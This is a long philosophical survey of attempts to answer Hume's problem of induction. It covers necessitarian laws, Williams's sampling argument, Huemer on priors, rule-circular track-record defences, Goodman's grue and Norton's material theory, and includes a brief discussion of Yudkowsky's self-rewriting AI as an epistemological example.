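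Armstrong might reply that a connection with a time limit would not be a necessary one. But he believes that laws are contingent, so two properties connected in our world might have been unconnected. Beebee compares such a connection to Everest's being taller than K2, which is also contingent and could end if the earth's crust moved enough. She recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because properties, unlike mountains, don't change.

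The philosopher Brian Ellis makes the connection tighter. He holds that repelling other electrons is part of what it is to be an electron, so nothing could be an electron without doing so. *Necessarily the old riddle* applies Beebee's objection to both Ellis and Armstrong. A sceptic can also accept Ellis's account of electrons and ask why the particles in tomorrow's wires should be electrons, rather than something that has behaved just like them until now.

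Foster answers that a law with a time limit is a worse explanation. He finds it "more mysterious, inherently more puzzling, than one which is temporally universal". If a law lapses at noon, we want to know why it lapses then. *On Induction* (2013) defends Armstrong similarly, arguing that timeless necessity explains the record better. But Psillos (2017) rejects the whole strategy in *Induction and Natural Necessities*.

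Foster is right that scientists would prefer the timeless law. But "the bias has lasted so far" can't be less probable than "the bias lasts for ever", because a bias that lasts for ever has also lasted so far. Foster therefore has to compare a bias that lasts for ever with one that lasts until now *and then stops*. A bias that stops does seem more puzzling, but this depends partly on how people describe the tosses. The gambler who classifies tosses as "hails" can say that the coin always lands hails without mentioning any date. To her, a coin that keeps landing heads changes its behaviour after the tenth toss.

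Even if everyone agreed on which law is more mysterious, the gambler would still need a reason to believe that the less mysterious law is more likely to be true. Johns's example of Copernicus shows how hard such a reason is to find. In Ptolemy's earth-centred model, each of the five planets has a circular motion exactly synchronized with the sun's, and nothing in the model explains why. In Copernicus's model, the earth goes round the sun, so its yearly motion affects how every planet appears to move. The two models were about equally accurate. Copernicus preferred his own because he believed that nature does nothing in vain, and he was right that the planets orbit the sun. But a creator could have built Ptolemy's universe. Arguing that the less contrived explanation has usually turned out to be true, and therefore will again, relies on induction.

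The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gilbert Harman, who treated induction as a special case of inference to the best explanation. If he was right, neither can independently support the other. Armstrong says that inferring to the best explanation is "part of what it is to be rational". This claim resembles P. F. Strawson's defence of induction and is open to Salmon's objection that people can call an inference rational without having any reason to think its conclusion true.

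Bhogal assumes that Beebee is right and that Armstrong cannot convince a sceptic. But he argues that people who believe in necessary connections can at least explain coherently why they trust induction, whereas people who think that nothing connects one event with the next have trouble doing so. If he is right, this is a reason to believe in necessary connections, but it doesn't solve Ayer's problem, which was to find a proof.

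### Most samples resemble their population

In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), the American philosopher Donald Williams tried to justify induction without appealing to laws or explanations. Stove later defended and improved his argument. Its first premise is the proportional syllogism. For example, if 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, and someone who knows nothing else relevant is about to take one out, the probability that it will be red is 99 per cent. Williams regarded the rule as a principle of logic.

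The second premise is mathematical. Suppose someone will toss a coin a million times before it wears out, and consider every possible sample of 2,500 of those tosses. If a proportion *r* of the million tosses land heads, the proportion of heads varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(*r*(1 − *r*)/2,500), according to a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is greatest when *r* is one half, at 0.01, or one percentage point. About 95 per cent of samples are then within two standard deviations, or two percentage points, of the true proportion. If 90 per cent of the tosses land heads, the standard deviation is only 0.6 of a point, and about 99.9 per cent of samples are within two points of the true proportion.

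These figures depend heavily on the size of the sample but hardly at all on the size of the population, so they would be the same for a population of a billion tosses. If half of all tosses land heads, only about 31 per cent of samples of 25 tosses come within two percentage points of the true proportion.

Williams combines the two premises. A sample "matches" if its proportion of heads is within two percentage points of the true one. About 95 per cent or more of all possible samples of 2,500 tosses match. Observing 2,500 tosses is like taking one of these samples from a barrel containing them all, so ours probably matches. If all 2,500 landed heads, then probably at least 98 per cent of the million do, and we should expect heads on the next toss. The argument does not assume that nature is uniform. Campbell and Franklin (2004) conclude in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* that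 it defeats Hume's scepticism.

### From most samples to this one

The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns samples in general, and the gambler has seen what her particular sample contains. Suppose that 50 per cent of the balls are red in 999 of every 1,000 barrels, and 53 per cent are red in the other one. Someone picks a barrel at random, draws 2,500 balls at random and finds that exactly 53 per cent are red. About 95 per cent of samples from either type of barrel match, but this sample matches only if it came from the rare type. A barrel of the rare type is about 90 times as likely to produce such a sample, but there are 999 times as many barrels of the common type, so the probability that this sample matches is only about 8 per cent. If the two types were equally common, the probability would be about 99 per cent.

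The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Ian Hacking's explanation of the mistake. If most samples match, a person who always says "my sample matches" will usually be right. But it does not follow that she should be confident every time, whatever her sample contains. To work out how confident to be, she needs Bayes' rule and a prior.

The same thing happens to the gambler who treats all sequences of tosses as equally likely, and she has no information about her coin. Her case therefore meets an objection that Williams's defenders could raise to the barrel example, that it provides extra information whereas the proportional syllogism is for people who have none. She accepts Williams's arithmetic and, before the first toss, agrees that the first 2,500 tosses will probably match the full million. If they all land heads, however, she still expects half of the other 997,500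 to land heads. That would make about 50.1 per cent heads overall, so she is practically certain that her sample does not match. The fact that most samples match does not show that she is unreasonable, though she may be.

### Whether the sample must be random

Many critics have objected that Williams's argument works only for random samples. The philosopher Marcus Giaquinto imagined many non-black ravens living in remote places where people rarely see them. Our sample of ravens would then mislead us, even though most samples of that size would not. The problem is extreme for the gambler's coin, because every toss in her sample comes before every toss she wants to predict.

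Campbell and Franklin reply that we don't need to know that a sample is unbiased, as long as we have no reason to think it is biased. Suppose a dog fetches a ball from the barrel of 99 red balls and one other. If we know that its owner has trained it to avoid red, we should not expect a red ball. If we know nothing about its training, we should expect one, because the owner might just as easily have trained it to avoid another colour. Williams called the demand for knowledge that a sample is unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", because we could meet it only by already knowing what the population is like. Campbell and Franklin also see no a priori reason why tosses close together in time should be less representative than tosses spread over centuries. Experience does give us such reasons in some cases, such as the colours of animals and how people vote, and in those cases we should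 take them into account.

*An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* partly supports them with the example of a tube containing 100 white balls in single file. Someone draws a number from a hat and paints the ball in that position black. A person who takes the ball at one end can be 99 per cent confident that it is white, even though she was always going to take that ball. Similarly, a sample made up entirely of past tosses could be as good as a random one if the misleading samples are scattered at random among the possible ones. But we seem to need the principle of indifference to establish that they are scattered this way without relying on experience. Someone could also apply that principle to whether a demon has rigged her sample. If she thinks there is even a 10 per cent chance that one has, she can't be more than 90 per cent confident that the sample matches.

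Campbell and Franklin would call the demon a bare possibility, and they hold that such possibilities cancel each other out. This is convincing in the dog example, because we know that few people train dogs to avoid red balls. But for someone who is not yet entitled to learn from experience, the claim that these possibilities cancel out is another assumption about prior probabilities.

The proportional syllogism also causes trouble when several statistics are available. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, supposes that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, but 97 per cent of those with tuberculosis do. The usual rule is to rely on the narrowest group for which we have figures. This gives a probability of 17 per cent for a 21-year-old about whom we know nothing else, and 97 per cent if he has tuberculosis. If he does not have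 it, the rule gives 17 per cent again, because we have no separate figure for people without the disease. But the first probability must be a weighted average of the other two, which is possible only if the probability that he has tuberculosis is zero. A defender could reasonably reply that the figure for people without tuberculosis must be below 17 per cent. To calculate it, however, she must estimate how common the disease is, so she can no longer take the probability directly from a known frequency.

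### Huemer on evidence and priors

Both arguments depend on assumptions about which possibilities are more probable before anyone has observed anything. The American philosopher Michael Huemer thinks all reasoning from observation depends on such assumptions. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, he uses this to argue against empiricism, the view that nobody has a priori justification for any synthetic claim.

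One of Huemer's examples is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported statistically significant evidence of precognition in eight of nine experiments. In one, people guessed which of two curtains would have a picture behind it before a computer chose the curtain at random. Huemer attributes the results to chance because he considers precognition extremely improbable to begin with. He could defend this low prior by citing earlier hoaxes and failed experiments, but how far those count against precognition depends on other priors. Since nobody can keep citing earlier evidence forever, he concludes that some priors must be justified independently of observation.

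Bayesians often reply that people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates. Huemer answers that we only ever have a limited amount of evidence, and that however much we have, almost any conclusion follows from some choice of priors. Suppose the evidence is 100 times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident in the hypothesis ends up 99 per cent confident, but someone who starts at one in 10,000 ends up at only about 1 per cent. If all priors are equally reasonable, both conclusions are too. But even a mild restriction on priors would greatly narrow the range of conclusions. If reasonable priors for the hypothesis lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the final probabilities all lie between about 92 and 99.9 per cent.

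Huemer's argument establishes that *if* observations ever justify beliefs about the unobserved, then some priors have an a priori justification. A sceptic can accept this and deny that observations ever do. Huemer replies that it is far more plausible that some priors are reasonable, although nobody has yet worked out which, than that chemists have no reason to think water consists of hydrogen and oxygen rather than sodium and uranium. This is a good reason to prefer his view to scepticism, but it assumes that we have inductive knowledge. The argument is a bigger problem for Ayer, who was an empiricist but also thought it rational to let past experience guide us. Ayer could answer that when he calls the gambler's expectation rational, he is only applying our standards, not claiming to know anything a priori about the coin.

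According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer has also proposed choosing priors by applying the principle of indifference only to the possibilities that are most basic in the order of explanation. A coin's bias helps to explain how it lands, so this seems to favour Laplace's prior, which treats all biases as equally likely. But this assumes that the coin has the same bias on every toss. If each toss could have its own chance of heads, unrelated to the others, and we are indifferent about each chance, the probability of heads is always 1/2, however many heads have come before. To rule this out, Huemer needs an a priori reason to think that a lasting bias is more likely than one that changes with every toss, which is much the same claim Foster made about laws.

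## Using induction to support induction

Kant, Armstrong and Williams all looked for an a priori reason to expect heads. Most people, though, would say they trust induction because it has worked so far. Hume and Ayer dismissed this answer as circular, which is the second horn of the dilemma. Several later philosophers replied that the argument is not circular in the way that makes an argument worthless.

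We judge many other methods by their records. In *Tracking Track Records*, Lipton (2000) recalls a meteorologist telling him, perhaps jokingly, that "persistence forecasting" still compared well with more sophisticated methods. A persistence forecaster predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. We could check her claim by counting how often such forecasts have come true. People check thermometers and witnesses in the same way. Lipton sees no reason to treat induction differently, because the claim that a method is reliable is a claim about the world like any other.

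### The track-record argument

The argument is a defence of a rule of inference, which we can call R. Under R, if most of the As observed so far have been Bs, we should infer that most As are Bs and that the next A will probably be a B. A use of R succeeds if the next A is a B.

1. People who had found bread nourishing expected the next loaf to nourish them, and it did.
2. A gambler who had seen a coin land only heads expected another head, and got one.
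3. Many other uses of R turned out the same way, so most observed uses of R have succeeded.
4. Therefore most uses of R succeed, and the next one probably will.

The step from line 3 to line 4 is itself a use of R, in which the As are uses of R and the Bs are successful ones.

The argument is not premise-circular, because its premises cover only uses of R whose results are already known and do not include the conclusion. Salmon gives a real example of premise-circularity from geometry. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's fifth postulate, which concerns parallel lines, from his other four. Their proofs failed because each relied on an extra assumption equivalent to the fifth.

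But the track-record argument is rule-circular, because it uses R to reach the conclusion that R is reliable. Salmon thinks this is just as bad, and he gives a deductive example. People commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent when they infer P from "if P, then Q" and Q. Salmon's example uses this fallacy to defend itself: if affirming the consequent is valid, then coal is black; coal is black; so affirming the consequent is valid. Logicians count both premises as true, and the conclusion follows by affirming the consequent, which is still a fallacy. Anyone who defends the track-record argument has to explain why it is better than this one.

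### Black and Braithwaite

Max Black's version of the argument concludes only that the next use of the rule will probably succeed. His rule also requires people to have examined the As under a wide variety of conditions. To exclude affirming the consequent, he adds that we must have no independent reason to reject the rule. We do have a reason to reject affirming the consequent, because it often leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

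Black did not think he had answered Hume. According to Salmon, he held that induction needs no general justification, and he accepted that anyone who rejects all inductive arguments will reject this one too. He claimed only that the argument can raise our confidence in a rule we already trust to some degree. This is possible because inductive support comes in degrees, whereas a deduction is either valid or not.

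Suppose the gambler thinks that predictions made with R come true about seven times in ten. She looks up 1,000 of them and finds that 900 came true. Using R, she now expects a success rate closer to nine in ten. If only 550 had come true, she would have had to lower her estimate.

This is reasonable if the gambler is already entitled to some confidence in R. Salmon replies that Black has not shown she is. Someone who starts with no confidence in R can't gain any from the 900 successes, because she has no reason to let them affect her expectations.

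The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite claimed more in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). A critical article, *Braithwaite's Inductive Justification of Induction* (1961), called his attempt the most carefully constructed of its kind, though misguided. On Lipton's account, Braithwaite's defence relies on the view that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process. Suppose that R is reliable, and that someone believes this without knowing it. She then works through the track-record argument. She knows the premises and reaches the conclusion by a rule that usually leads from truths to truths, so she now *knows* that R is reliable. An argument of the form "P, therefore P" can't give her new knowledge in this way, because she would already have to know P to know the premise.

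### Van Cleve and Papineau

The American philosopher James Van Cleve defended a similar view in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that if the rule R is in fact reliable, a person with justified beliefs in the premises can use it to form a justified belief in the conclusion. The person doesn't first need any reason to believe that R is reliable. This is an externalist view of justification.

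Van Cleve's claim is conditional, so a sceptic can accept it and still ask whether R is in fact reliable. In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, Papineau reports that Van Cleve seems to deny that reliabilists have to answer this question, which Papineau thinks is a mistake. A gambler can know that the coin will land heads without defending induction, but a philosopher who claims that induction gives us knowledge *because* it is reliable should be able to support that claim.

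Papineau uses the track-record argument to support induction. He has already argued that knowledge requires reliability, not certainty, so he does not regard the logical invalidity of induction as a reason to distrust it. The sceptic can still complain that Papineau is assuming that induction is reliable. He replies that whether it is reliable is a question of fact, so he has looked at the evidence using his normal methods. These include induction, but he says we have to start with some methods or "lapse into philosophical catatonia". Descartes wanted to start only with introspection and intuition because he was looking for certainty, which Papineau thinks we don't need.

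Papineau therefore says that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It is meant for people who have no reason to distrust induction, and it gives them grounds for concluding that induction is reliable and so yields knowledge. It is not meant to rehabilitate induction after someone has found a fault in it.

### Counter-induction supports itself too

Suppose a second gambler uses counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened so far. Both gamblers watch the coin land heads twenty times and start predicting after the first toss. The first gambler predicts heads every time and is right on all nineteen predictions, while the second predicts tails every time and is always wrong. When a friend advises the second gambler to change her method, she bets on tails again, answering that her method has failed every time so far, so it will probably succeed next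 time.

Salmon argues that the counter-inductive gambler's reasoning exactly parallels Black's. Both gamblers start from the same facts, because counter-induction fails whenever induction succeeds, and each uses her own rule to conclude that it will work on the next toss. Black would answer that we have independent reasons to reject counter-induction, since its simple forms lead to contradictions. Salmon responds that if nobody had noticed those contradictions, the argument for counter-induction would have met Black's conditions, and for all we know, induction has a flaw that nobody has noticed yet.

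The second gambler can defend counter-induction in this way only while it keeps failing. If it built up a good record, her own rule would lead her to expect it to fail. Induction, by contrast, supports itself only when it has a good record. That seems much better, but a good record is a reason to prefer a method only if past success is a sign of future success, and the second gambler thinks it is a sign of failure.

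Papineau mentions that the parallel may be imperfect, but his reply doesn't depend on this. He agrees that the track-record argument can't persuade a counter-inductivist, or anyone else who doesn't already make inductions, but says it was never meant to. He thinks people expect a good argument to persuade every intelligent being only because they still assume that knowledge requires certainty.

Papineau is right that an argument can be good even if it doesn't persuade everyone. But the second gambler can copy his defence. She can say that she has to start with some method, that nobody has given her a reason to distrust hers, and that she has checked it in her normal way and found it reliable. Papineau would answer that induction really is reliable and counter-induction isn't, so he has knowledge and she doesn't. If that is true, he does have an advantage over her. But she and the sceptic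 both dispute it, and he can't settle the dispute by pointing out that his method supports itself, because her method supports itself too.

The argument may also make it too easy for people who have no doubts about induction to justify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* considers the suggestion that circular arguments fail only when someone already doubts the source they are meant to support. It objects that people who had never considered whether a source was reliable could then come to know too easily that it was.

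### A test that induction might have failed

Lipton deals with this worry by distinguishing the track-record argument from what he calls self-certification. Suppose someone argues that her thermometer is reliable because it has always been right, but she has never checked it against anything else. Her only reason for thinking it was right is that she trusts it. Her argument is worthless because she would have reached the same conclusion however bad the thermometer was.

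Braithwaite's defence does not exclude this argument. If the thermometer is in fact reliable, its owner formed her beliefs about past temperatures in a reliable way, so she would count as learning that it is reliable without ever checking it. Lipton therefore adds the requirement that she would not have drawn her conclusion if it had been false. Barnett also treats self-verification as defective, but says it is an open question whether rule-circular defences of inference rules are defective too.

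The track-record argument can meet Lipton's requirement. People don't use R to find out whether yesterday's bread nourished them or how the last toss landed. They eat the bread and look at the coin, so if R had been a bad rule, they could have seen it fail. Part of Papineau's version has more trouble meeting the requirement. His examples of past inductions have conclusions such as "all ravens are black", which nobody can check completely, and he says we know by induction that they were true. Unless people went on to look at more ravens, this uses induction to certify its own conclusions.

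Lipton considers the objection that the track record is not a real test, because we could learn nothing from a bad one. If R had mostly failed, we would need induction to infer that it would go on failing, and induction would by then be discredited. Lipton replies that this doesn't matter, because a bad record would still have left us agnostic about R rather than convinced that it was reliable. One can go further than Lipton, since anyone who trusted R and found that it had mostly failed would have to infer, by R, that it would mostly fail in future, and so could not consistently go on trusting it.

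The simplest version of induction fails the test. Papineau concedes that many past inductions had false conclusions. Bertrand Russell described a chicken that expected its daily feed every morning, until the farmer wrung its neck. The record is far worse if we count patterns like the one in Goodman's puzzle about "grue". For each of the coin's twenty tosses, someone could have invented a word like "hails" that switches from heads to tails at that toss, and anyone who extended the pattern of hails would have been wrong. A rule that extends *every* observed pattern has therefore failed much more often than it has succeeded. Papineau concludes that our real methods must be more selective, and that we should examine their record instead.

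His own suggestion for a more selective method comes from fundamental physics. Physicists, he proposes, consider only theories that have a certain kind of physical simplicity, and use observations to choose between them. They will inevitably conclude that the universe is made of things that are simple in this way, which would explain why their method is reliable. But this inevitability is a problem if we accept Lipton's requirement. The method can fail the test only if no simple theory fits the observations. Otherwise, people who consider only simple theories will conclude that the world is simple even if it isn't.

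Lipton claims that the track-record argument is no worse than any other induction, and that people who already make inductions can learn something from it. He does not claim to have answered Hume. His claim is a good reply to the charge that the argument has a special fault. But a sceptic can agree that the argument is as good as the inference from twenty heads to a twenty-first, because she thinks that neither gives us any reason to believe its conclusion.

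### Yudkowsky on examining one's own reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, reached a position close to Papineau's by thinking about how to build an AI that can rewrite its own program. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he says that when he writes about using induction to support induction, he is imagining such an AI deciding whether to change the part of itself that performs induction. He sees no reason for the AI not to use induction in that decision.

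Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, applies the same idea to people. He argues that we should keep examining induction with our best reasoning rather than accept it as an unexamined assumption. That reasoning itself depends on induction, but we have nothing else to examine it with. His own examination follows a loop. He expects the future to resemble the past at the simplest and most stable level he can identify, because this has usually worked. A simple universe would explain why it has worked, and natural selection would explain why human brains can notice that it has.

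Yudkowsky denies that this loop is ordinary circular logic. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Believing the sheet would be a hopeless way to learn about helium, because nothing connects the writing with real atoms. He admits in *My Kind of Reflection* that he has not worked out the exact difference between the loops he accepts and the ones he rejects. Lipton's requirement explains part of the difference, since the writing would be the same whatever the mass of a helium atom was.

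Yudkowsky also doesn't think a set of beliefs is trustworthy just because it is consistent. If you draw an imaginary map of a city and make four copies, all five maps will agree and all will be wrong. He expects people who examine their methods to improve them. For example, Thor intuitively seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations. After learning more about how the universe works, scientists adopted a mathematical idea of simplicity by which the equations are simpler. They used their existing standards to correct those same standards, so using a method to examine itself can change the method.

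*Dissolving the Problem of Induction* interprets Yudkowsky as papering over the problem by assuming, as an axiom, that we live in a universe where induction works. Its author was once satisfied with this, but now agrees with Deutsch that science does not rely on induction and so needs no circular argument to justify it. The interpretation is not quite fair to Yudkowsky, who refuses to exempt any assumption from examination. He also says that if the future stopped resembling the past even at the most basic level, and he somehow survived, he would have to start questioning induction. But an examination that relies on induction throughout will help someone who doubts induction no more than an axiom would.

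Yudkowsky acknowledges that other minds could reason in a similar circle. He imagines beings who believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a method that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He concludes that one should not be born with a stupid prior, but doubts that this will satisfy philosophers.

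He also makes a more practical argument that if we would not want an AI to rewrite itself to stop using induction, we should not call induction unjustifiable. But we would not want this because we expect induction to keep working, and Hume expected that too. Hume could have advised the AI to keep using induction while denying that any argument supports it. An AI using counter-induction with a bad record would also keep its method, because it would expect better results next time.

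Yudkowsky's best reason for thinking that we are not in such an AI's position is that our minds are not random. Natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of what usually happens, which helps explain why people's expectations have so often been right. But natural selection could favour only brains that suited the world as it had been up to then. Our ancestors would have survived just as well if the patterns they relied on were going to end tomorrow, so their survival gives the gambler no independent reason to expect heads on the next toss.

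## Replacing one principle of uniformity with many local assumptions

The charge of circularity depends on inductions having something in common. Hume and Ayer thought they all rely on the uniformity principle, and Black and Papineau defended a single rule for making them. But if the prediction about the coin rests on an assumption about coins, and the evidence for that assumption concerns metals, the reasoning is not yet circular. Several philosophers of science think induction in general works like this. Part of their case comes from a puzzle about the colour of emeralds.

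### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman published the puzzle in 1955 and called it the new riddle of induction. It uses a future time *t*, such as midnight tonight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an object as "grue" if it is observed before *t* and is green, or is not observed before *t* and is blue.

Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Each of them is also grue, because someone observed it before *t*. A person who extends observed patterns can therefore argue in two ways:

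- All observed emeralds are green, so all emeralds are green.
- All observed emeralds are grue, so all emeralds are grue.

Suppose a miner digs up a new emerald tomorrow. It will be green if the first conclusion is true and blue if the second is. The two arguments have the same form and rely on the same stones, but they make incompatible predictions. The second conclusion requires only that the undiscovered emeralds are already blue, not that any emerald changes colour.

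Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before *t* and bleen otherwise, so her definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in earlier predictions. That describes our habits well, but a follower of Hume will ask why a word's history makes predictions that use it more likely to be true.

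The uniformity principle doesn't help to choose between the two conclusions, because nature is uniform in one respect if all emeralds are green and in another if they are all grue. The future also can't resemble the past in every respect. In *How to Solve Hume's Problem of Induction* (2017), Jackson calls a thing "ribble" if it is red up to now or not red afterwards. Past raspberries have all been both red and ribble, so if future raspberries resembled them in both respects, they would have to be both red and not red.

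To make the principle useful, someone would have to add that emeralds are uniform in colour, that bread is uniform in its effect on the body, and so on. But these additions are particular facts about emeralds and bread, and they alone would support the inferences.

### From "each induction" to "all inductions"

The American philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume's reasoning contains a logical mistake, and Samir Okasha examined the charge in 2005. Everyone has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is everyone's mother. Likewise, every induction may presuppose something about the world without all inductions presupposing the same thing. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier-shift fallacy because it changes the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some".

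Hume's charge of circularity requires that all inductions rely on the same assumption. If they rely on different assumptions, a person can support one assumption with an induction that relies on another.

Suppose the gambler has found a head on both sides of her coin. She expects heads on the next toss because stamped metal keeps its shape. If someone asks how she knows that, she can cite experience with keys and cutlery, and measurements of the temperature at which metals soften. Those measurements depend on facts about thermometers. Sober makes the same point about the sunrise. When people ask why we expect the sun to rise, we cite the theory of planetary motion, and if they question the theory, we cite other observations and theories.

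A defender of Hume could combine all these assumptions and call the result the uniformity principle. But the gambler's prediction doesn't depend on all of them. She needs the one about stamped metal, and she can use others to support it without assuming what she wants to prove.

Her difficulty is that the circle has become a regress, in which each assumption needs support from an induction that rests on its own assumption. Karl Popper had already stated the problem of induction in this form. He argued that a law of nature needs a principle of induction to support it, that this principle needs a higher principle, and so on without end.

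Sober thought the regress was as damaging as the circle. In his view, observations support a hypothesis only together with a background theory, so present observations alone never support a belief about anything beyond the here and now. He concluded that Hume's argument for scepticism fails but that the scepticism survives. Okasha was more hopeful, and wrote that "perhaps infinite regresses are less bad than vicious circles after all". Ayer could accept the correction and restate his proof as a regress.

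### How little a prediction presupposes

Jackson asks what he must assume to make a single prediction. He has eaten at Tony's Pizzeria nineteen times in four years, and the pizza was good each time, so he infers that it will be good next Friday. He doesn't have to assume that the future will resemble the past in general. He doesn't even have to assume that good restaurants stay good, because he thinks restaurants in his small city are more predictable than those in New York. Nor does he assume that Tony's will stay good forever, since he wouldn't predict good pizza there in a hundred years.

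Jackson argues that the most plausible candidate is the claim that *if* the pizza was good on all nineteen visits, it will be good next Friday. More generally, someone who reasons inductively from E to H presupposes "if E then H". Ayer used a conditional of this type in the first stage of his 1972 proof, before he introduced the uniformity principle.

Jackson shows that a sceptic can rebuild the argument even from this modest presupposition. A natural way to establish "if E then H" is to suppose that E is true and infer H from it. But if that inference is inductive, it already presupposes the conditional. Jackson compares this with someone who judges that she will be at the office at nine tomorrow, and infers that purple aliens will not permanently abduct her tonight. Her conclusion follows, but she has learned nothing about aliens, because she took that conclusion for granted when she judged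 that she would be at the office. The sceptic concludes that if there is no other rational way to reach "if E then H", inductive reasoning is irrational.

This argument contains neither the uniformity principle nor any general rule of inference. So although Jackson agrees that people usually don't follow general rules when they make inductions, he denies that observing this is enough to solve the problem.

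He regards the sceptic's conclusion as obviously false and tries to find the mistake behind it. His answer includes a psychological explanation of how people judge that if E then H without realising that they have settled the matter rationally. Like Papineau, he writes for people who already trust induction, and he thinks trying to convert a sceptic is pointless.

The sceptic's weakest premise is that there is no other way to support the conditional. Jackson might know that Tony's still has the same cook and suppliers, and that kitchens with a settled staff seldom get much worse in a week. These claims rest on other inductions, about staff and suppliers, not on the inference from nineteen good pizzas to a twentieth.

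### Norton's material theory

In 2003, John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, first published an account of induction based on facts like these. According to his "material theory", an induction is good because of facts about its subject matter, unlike a deduction, which is good because of its form. On this view, no rule of induction holds everywhere, which Norton sums up in the slogan "all induction is local".

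In *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, De Grefte retells Norton's main example, which compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The inferences have the same form, but only the first is good. Norton explains that chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties. No such fact holds for wax, since people use the word for many different mixtures.

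The word "generally" is needed because some elements, such as sulphur, exist in several forms with different melting points. The fact about elements therefore makes the conclusion about bismuth very likely but does not entail it, so the inference remains an induction. If Norton had said that elements are *always* uniform, he would have turned the inference into a deduction with a general premise, which is how some critics have read him.

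The theory answers a question that troubled John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, namely why one instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while a great many instances without a single exception may establish very little. Marie Curie prepared one sample of radium chloride and inferred that all samples would form crystals of the same type. In a 2025 summary of his work, Norton argues that nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals justified her inference. No such fact was available for wax, and counting more samples would not have made up for that.

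Norton treats statistical inference the same way. He holds that people can draw conclusions about a population from a sample because the sample is random. He therefore sides with Donald Williams's critics, who thought Williams's argument from the arithmetic of samples worked only for random samples.

The material theory also explains why mineralogists expect the next emerald to be green. Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green, and nothing known about these metals suggests that their effect depends on when someone first looks at the stone. These facts explain scientists' confidence better than any general preference for familiar words does.

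Norton concludes that the problem of induction disappears because, in his view, there are no universal rules of induction to justify. The problem, as he understands it, is that any justification of a universal rule must use either the same rule, which is circular, or a different one, which starts a regress.

### Chains of facts

Even so, someone who relies on the fact about elements must have evidence for it. That evidence is inductive and depends on further facts. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (Norton, 2024) accepts that this produces both regresses and circles, but argues that they are harmless.

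He first compares a regress of rules with a regress of facts. To justify the rule of extending observed patterns, someone might appeal to inference to the best explanation. To justify that, she might claim it has passed severe tests, and to justify relying on severe tests, she might turn to Bayesian probability. After three or four steps she has no more rules to appeal to, and each step is more doubtful than the last.

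A regress of facts looks quite different. Physicists are sure that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, because energy is conserved. Their evidence for that law comes from many places. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz went through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and found each time that when one capacity for work disappeared, another replaced it. His survey relied on experiments such as James Joule's measurements of how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Norton admits that this reads like a dull textbook chapter, which is his point, since each step is an ordinary piece of science with its own evidence.

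Norton denies that every fact needs support from a more general one, which would still lead to an endless regress. Archaeologists use historical records to check radiocarbon dates, and radiocarbon to check the dates in historical records. He compares such findings to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up, whereas each course of a tower rests only on the courses below it.

This makes some circles unavoidable. Norton thinks a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves open what we should believe. Rules that support themselves fail this test, because bad rules such as counter-induction can also support themselves. He borrows another example from Igor Douven, in which scientists always infer the *worst* explanation of their evidence. Their theories keep failing, and the worst explanation of these failures is that their method is reliable, so they infer that it is.

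The radiocarbon example is stronger because the two methods could have disagreed. If radiocarbon had dated objects from a well-documented tomb to the wrong millennium, archaeologists would have noticed, so the agreement meets Lipton's requirement. But the agreement covers only objects that people have already tested. Anyone who dates the next object by radiocarbon also relies on carbon-14 decaying tomorrow as it does today.

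### How the first generalisation gets support

The most persistent objection concerns how the process starts. De Grefte sets out three possibilities for the chain of facts behind an induction. If the chain ends in pure observation, it is hard to see how observations could support the first general claim without another general claim. If it ends in a general claim, that claim has no support. If it never ends, every link is in doubt.

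In 2010, Thomas Kelly illustrated the first of these difficulties with the moment just before someone acquires her first piece of inductive knowledge. She knows only what she has observed and what follows from it deductively. According to the material theory, she needs a fact that connects her observations with something unobserved, but she can't know such a fact yet. John Worrall objected similarly that a chain of justification must contain universal claims somewhere, so Norton still had to account for the first generalisation.

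Norton originally answered that the chain might end in "brute facts of experience". In the preface to the 2024 book, he concedes that Worrall and Kelly were right to find this inadequate. He had also admitted in his previous book, *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), that there was "something like a regress".

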